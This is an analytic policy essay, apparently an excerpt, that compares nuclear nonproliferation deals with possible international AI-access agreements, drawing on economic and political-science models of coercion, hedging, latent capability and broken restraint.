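The most useful evidence comes from cutoffs that had nothing to do with the recipient's conduct. The enrichment shortage of 1974 and the suspension of Anthropic's models in 2026 mostly gave new momentum to plans that Brazil and European governments already had. Taiwan was doing weapons-related research both before and after Washington ended their defense treaty. South Korea is the exception, because Nixon's 1970 decision to withdraw troops helped persuade Park to start a weapons program. These few episodes suggest, but can't establish, that a cutoff more often speeds up or prolongs a hedge that a government already had in mind than creates a new one.

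### Why a dominant supplier might limit its own power

Economic theory predicts a much stronger reaction. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant country, the hegemon, that controls a service other countries depend on. Its main example is the international payment system, which becomes more useful to each bank as more banks join.

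Governments move first, by taxing or subsidizing what their firms buy. The hegemon then makes demands of foreign firms and threatens to cut off any that refuse. A government can't wait for the threat before building an alternative, because a financial system takes too long to build. A firm gives in as long as

V − T ≥ V₀

where V is what the firm earns with access, T is what the hegemon demands, and V₀ is what the firm would earn after a cutoff. The hegemon raises T until the two sides are equal. The firm therefore ends up with V₀, however valuable access was.

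A government that foresees this wants to raise V₀ and has no reason to care about V. Each use of the hegemon's service lowers V₀ by drawing customers away from the domestic one. In the basic version of the model, the government's best policy is to ban the foreign service entirely and subsidize its own. Clayton and colleagues regard that result as an extreme, and their more general model predicts a tendency toward separation. But each country that leaves makes the service less useful to those that remain, which gives them more reason to leave too.

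An invented example shows why the hegemon might want to restrain itself. Suppose access is worth 100 to a recipient. Its domestic alternative is worth 60 if everyone neglects it, or 75 if the government bans the foreign service and supports the domestic one. An unconstrained hegemon would demand 40, so the recipient would keep only 60. The recipient would do better to switch to its alternative and get 75, and the hegemon would collect nothing. If the hegemon could bind itself to take only 10, the recipient would stay and keep 90.

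Clayton and colleagues prove that a hegemon does better by committing to take a small enough fraction of V than by making no commitment, and that the other countries also gain compared with full separation. They suggest that international organizations such as the World Trade Organization may have served American interests by reassuring other countries enough that they were willing to depend on the United States.

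In an AI agreement, the restraint would be part of T. A recipient that raises V₀ by building its own data centers can refuse demands it would otherwise have to accept, so the provider can obtain less restraint. The provider also has to limit what it asks for, because a promise never to train frontier models is a very large demand, and a state that expects more demands to follow might prefer a worse domestic system from the start.

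In the model, a greedy hegemon deliberately cuts off firms that turn down its offer, and no others. Most of the wrongful cutoffs in the table are different. Anthropic's foreign customers, for example, lost access without being asked for anything, so a promise to demand less would not have helped them. Such a promise would help Saudi Arabia, whose nuclear agreement acquired a condition about Israel the day after the signing.

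The same theory suggests that a modest hedge may be enough. Clayton and colleagues find that the hegemon's power grows disproportionately as it approaches control of the whole supply, so a fall from 95% to 85% greatly reduces that power. For a medium-sized economy, the extra 10% from other suppliers may be a workable alternative. They estimate that the American-led group of countries often controls more than 80% or 90% of the financial services its targets use, which would explain why Washington relies so heavily on financial sanctions. If AI works similarly, a recipient could get much of its protection from one independent supplier or a stored open-weight model, without replacing all its American technology. A provider could therefore lose a lot of leverage to a small competitor.

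### From hedging to broken restraint

Only six of the ten rows in the table involve a promise to forgo nuclear weapons. Taiwan and North Korea worked on forbidden capabilities while still receiving benefits. South Korea gave up its French plant, although its scientists later ran small undeclared experiments. Iran stayed within its limits while the benefits lasted and for a year afterward. Japan and the UAE have kept their promises. Japan has far more usable material than any of the others, and the UAE has none.

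The visibility of a state's latent capability is a better guide to whether it will cheat than the amount, which clearly does not predict cheating. Inspectors could watch Japan's plutonium and Iran's centrifuges but not North Korea's enrichment program. This pattern is partly circular, because a state has to hide a capability that it has promised not to have. An agreement that allowed some open hedging would at least give honest recipients no reason to hide it.

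*Almost Nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) supports the same conclusion with more cases. Its data set of enrichment and reprocessing plants shows that 31 countries had such a capability at some time between 1939 and 2012, and that ten of them went on to build nuclear weapons. That share exaggerates the danger of a hedge, because some countries, such as the United States and the Soviet Union, built their plants to make bombs. But the 21 countries that did not build weapons had many reasons not to, including American threats, and some of them had started weapons programs and then abandoned them.

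Mattiacci and Jones model pursuing, acquiring and giving up nuclear weapons as stages that a state can move between in either direction. They find that latency makes pursuit and acquisition more likely. This is consistent with the count, because a factor can raise a risk considerably and still leave it well below 50 percent.

The benefits of latency short of a bomb are less clear. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that other countries were less likely to start military disputes with latent states. Mehta and Whitlark are more skeptical in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), and Iran's experience in 2025 is a reason to share their doubts.

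### Can the benefit itself feed the hedge?

Benefits can also add to the capability that the recipient has promised not to use. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, tested this on the IAEA's Technical Cooperation program, the most widely available source of nuclear assistance. The program is part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain, in which countries that forgo weapons are offered help with peaceful nuclear technology. Using data on projects since 1971, they found that states receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

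Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, reached a broader conclusion from more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that even seemingly innocuous help, such as training scientists or supplying power reactors, makes recipients more likely to pursue and eventually acquire nuclear weapons. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to the article in *Correspondence*.

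Such studies are hard to interpret because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help. Suppliers' choices also matter. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, another analysis of the same agreements, found that countries give nuclear help to strengthen allies, fellow democracies and the enemies of their enemies. A state with a powerful enemy is likely to want nuclear weapons with or without a foreign reactor, so including such states would make the aid look more dangerous than it is. Including protected allies would have the opposite effect. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so there is little data for separating these effects statistically.

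Hymans (2011) doubts that civilian help even adds to a developing country's ability to build weapons. Using the case of Yugoslavia under Tito, he argues that cooperation can seriously hamper a weapons effort by giving scientists more control over their own careers. A physicist who trained abroad, for example, can also find work there.

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller accepts that energy programs add technical capacity but argues that they also discourage proliferation politically, by making a parallel weapons program easier to detect and sanctions more painful. Japan's civilian program, for example, produces plutonium but also gives foreign fuel suppliers leverage over the country. Miller credits much of this political effect to policies adopted by people who feared that nuclear energy would spread weapons, so their fear may have helped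 prevent the spread they predicted.

The AI benefits on offer probably differ in the same way. Remote access to a model makes a recipient more dependent, and its engineers learn little about training one. Licensed chips and help with running large clusters resemble fuel-cycle assistance because they contribute directly to what the recipient has agreed not to do.

Selection can also hide a threat's success. In an earlier article, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argued that American sanctions have rarely stopped a weapons program already under way, but since the late 1970s have deterred dependent states from starting one. Sanctions look useless because the remaining targets are isolated governments with little to lose. The same could happen under an AI agreement. If a credible cutoff kept most members from cheating, the provider would use it only against the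 few it could not influence, and critics would conclude that the penalty did not work.

### How latency can hold the provider to its word

The political scientist William Spaniel argues that latent capability may be what keeps the provider providing benefits, whereas in the theories so far it is a risk that the provider would like to remove. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (2019) models repeated bargaining between a state that could build nuclear weapons and a rival that would like to stop it.

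Sometimes the rival need not offer anything. If it can credibly threaten a preventive war, or if nuclear weapons would cost too much, the other state refrains anyway. Between those extremes, the rival makes concessions roughly equal to what the weapons program would have been worth. The logic reduces to a simple rule, with all amounts per year. The potential builder keeps its promise if

b ≥ W − k

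where b is the benefit it receives, W is what it could extract from the rival once it had the weapons, and k is the cost of building them, spread over the years in which it would enjoy the results. The rival would rather pay b than face an armed opponent as long as b is less than W.

Suppose W is $10 billion and k is $4 billion. Any payment between $6 billion and $10 billion leaves both sides better off, because they share the $4 billion that would otherwise be spent on weapons. The provider has no incentive to stop paying, because the other state would then build weapons, and the provider would lose $10 billion a year instead of the smaller payment.

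Suppose the state had no latent capability. If starting again from nothing raised k to $12 billion, building would no longer pay, and the provider could reduce b to zero without provoking a response. Spaniel (2016), in *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, treats this problem as a major reason why states build weapons despite the deals available to them. A state that expects to lose its ability to build knows that its rival will then stop making concessions, so it may build while it still can.

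Very cheap weapons are no better for the potential builder. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), which describes an early version of the model, explains that if building costs too little, the state gains so much bargaining power that its rival no longer wants to pay and may attack instead. With k at $1 billion, the rival would have to pay at least $9 billion to avoid a loss of $10 billion. A state might therefore benefit from inspections or export controls that make its own breakout more expensive but not impossible.

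This version of the theory assumes that nobody can build in secret. Spaniel also considers a rival that is unsure how capable the other state is, or what it has already done. The rival may then do best to make an offer that could fail, since an offer large enough to satisfy the most capable opponent would concede more than necessary to a weak one. Washington now has this problem with Iran, because inspectors cannot find Iran's enriched uranium.

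### Which cases fit

Both theories tie a recipient's share of the gains to what it could do without the provider, but they describe different hedges. Clayton and colleagues describe substitution, a domestic replacement for the service the provider might withdraw, while Spaniel describes breakout, the ability to build what the recipient has agreed to forgo.

China's chip policy and Europe's data centers fit the substitution theory best. Both governments accept worse or more expensive technology to reduce their dependence, though far less drastically than the basic model predicts, and their companies still buy American products wherever they can. Brazil's deal with Germany also fits, except that Brazil had wanted the technology before it lost confidence in American supply.

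The origins of the North Korean and Iranian agreements fit Spaniel's theory. North Korea received oil and the promise of two reactors after unloading enough plutonium for several bombs, and Iran received sanctions relief after building about 19,000 centrifuges. North Korea also faced the commitment problem he identifies, because it was due to give up its spent fuel before the reactors were finished.

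The theory fits the ends of those agreements less well, since the ability to restart did not protect either country from a cutoff. It treats each state as a single actor that weighs consequences consistently from year to year, but new administrations inherited both deals. Latent capability can deter a provider from a cutoff only if the provider's current leaders believe the danger is real.

Duck of Minerva lists South Korea among the cases where concessions succeeded in securing restraint. But Washington relied mainly on threats, so the records of 1975 suggest something closer to Spaniel's case, in which the provider need not offer much. Taiwan gave way for similar reasons. The UAE accepted restraint without first building a capability to bargain with. Neither theory accounts for Japan, where nobody has shown that the plutonium led to any American concession.

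A recipient of AI benefits could face Spaniel's commitment problem even if the agreement lets it keep all its chips. If the provider keeps developing models, each new generation takes more computing power to match, so k rises every year until the provider no longer needs to provide benefits. A recipient that foresaw this would have reason to refuse the agreement or race while it still could. In a shared pause, by contrast, growing computing power makes breakout easier. This would make the provider's promises more reliable at first, but the recipient could eventually get so close to building a frontier model that the provider no longer thought it worthwhile to keep providing benefits.

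### When a substitution hedge leaves restraint intact

A hedge that only keeps services running need not undo the agreement, as long as losing the rest of the benefit would still hurt more than a breach would pay. In the notation of the earlier example, that requires

(q − p) × (1 − s) × L > B

where B is the value of a breach to the recipient. With q at 80%, p at 5%, a loss L of $50 billion and B at $20 billion, the hedge can cover up to about 47% of the loss. In other words, at least $27 billion of the benefit has to be something that the recipient can't replace.

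The provider should therefore care more about what the hedge replaces than about its cost. Tran cites research showing that open models trail proprietary ones by five to twelve months on benchmarks, so stored copies would protect routine public services far better than they would protect cyberdefense or scientific competition. If new models and research tools alone were worth more than $27 billion to the recipient, the provider could let the recipient insure every essential service and still deter a breach. The same hedge would leave the provider with almost no leverage over a recipient that mainly wanted reliable public services.

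The calculation also assumes that the hedge doesn't change B. A data center that could switch to training overnight would raise B, so either the hardware would need limits on training or inspectors would need to be able to detect training within days. A hedge can weaken restraint even if it involves no forbidden equipment. Iran's discounted oil sales to China made it easier for Iran to go without sanctions relief, and so probably reduced the pressure to return to the 2015 limits.

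Disclosing the size of a reserve helps both sides. A provider that knows the size can work out how much leverage it still has and adjust the benefit, while one that has to guess may offer too little or suspect a breakout. But the recipient gives up some secrecy, and it may not think the exchange worthwhile if it fears military attack as well as a cutoff.
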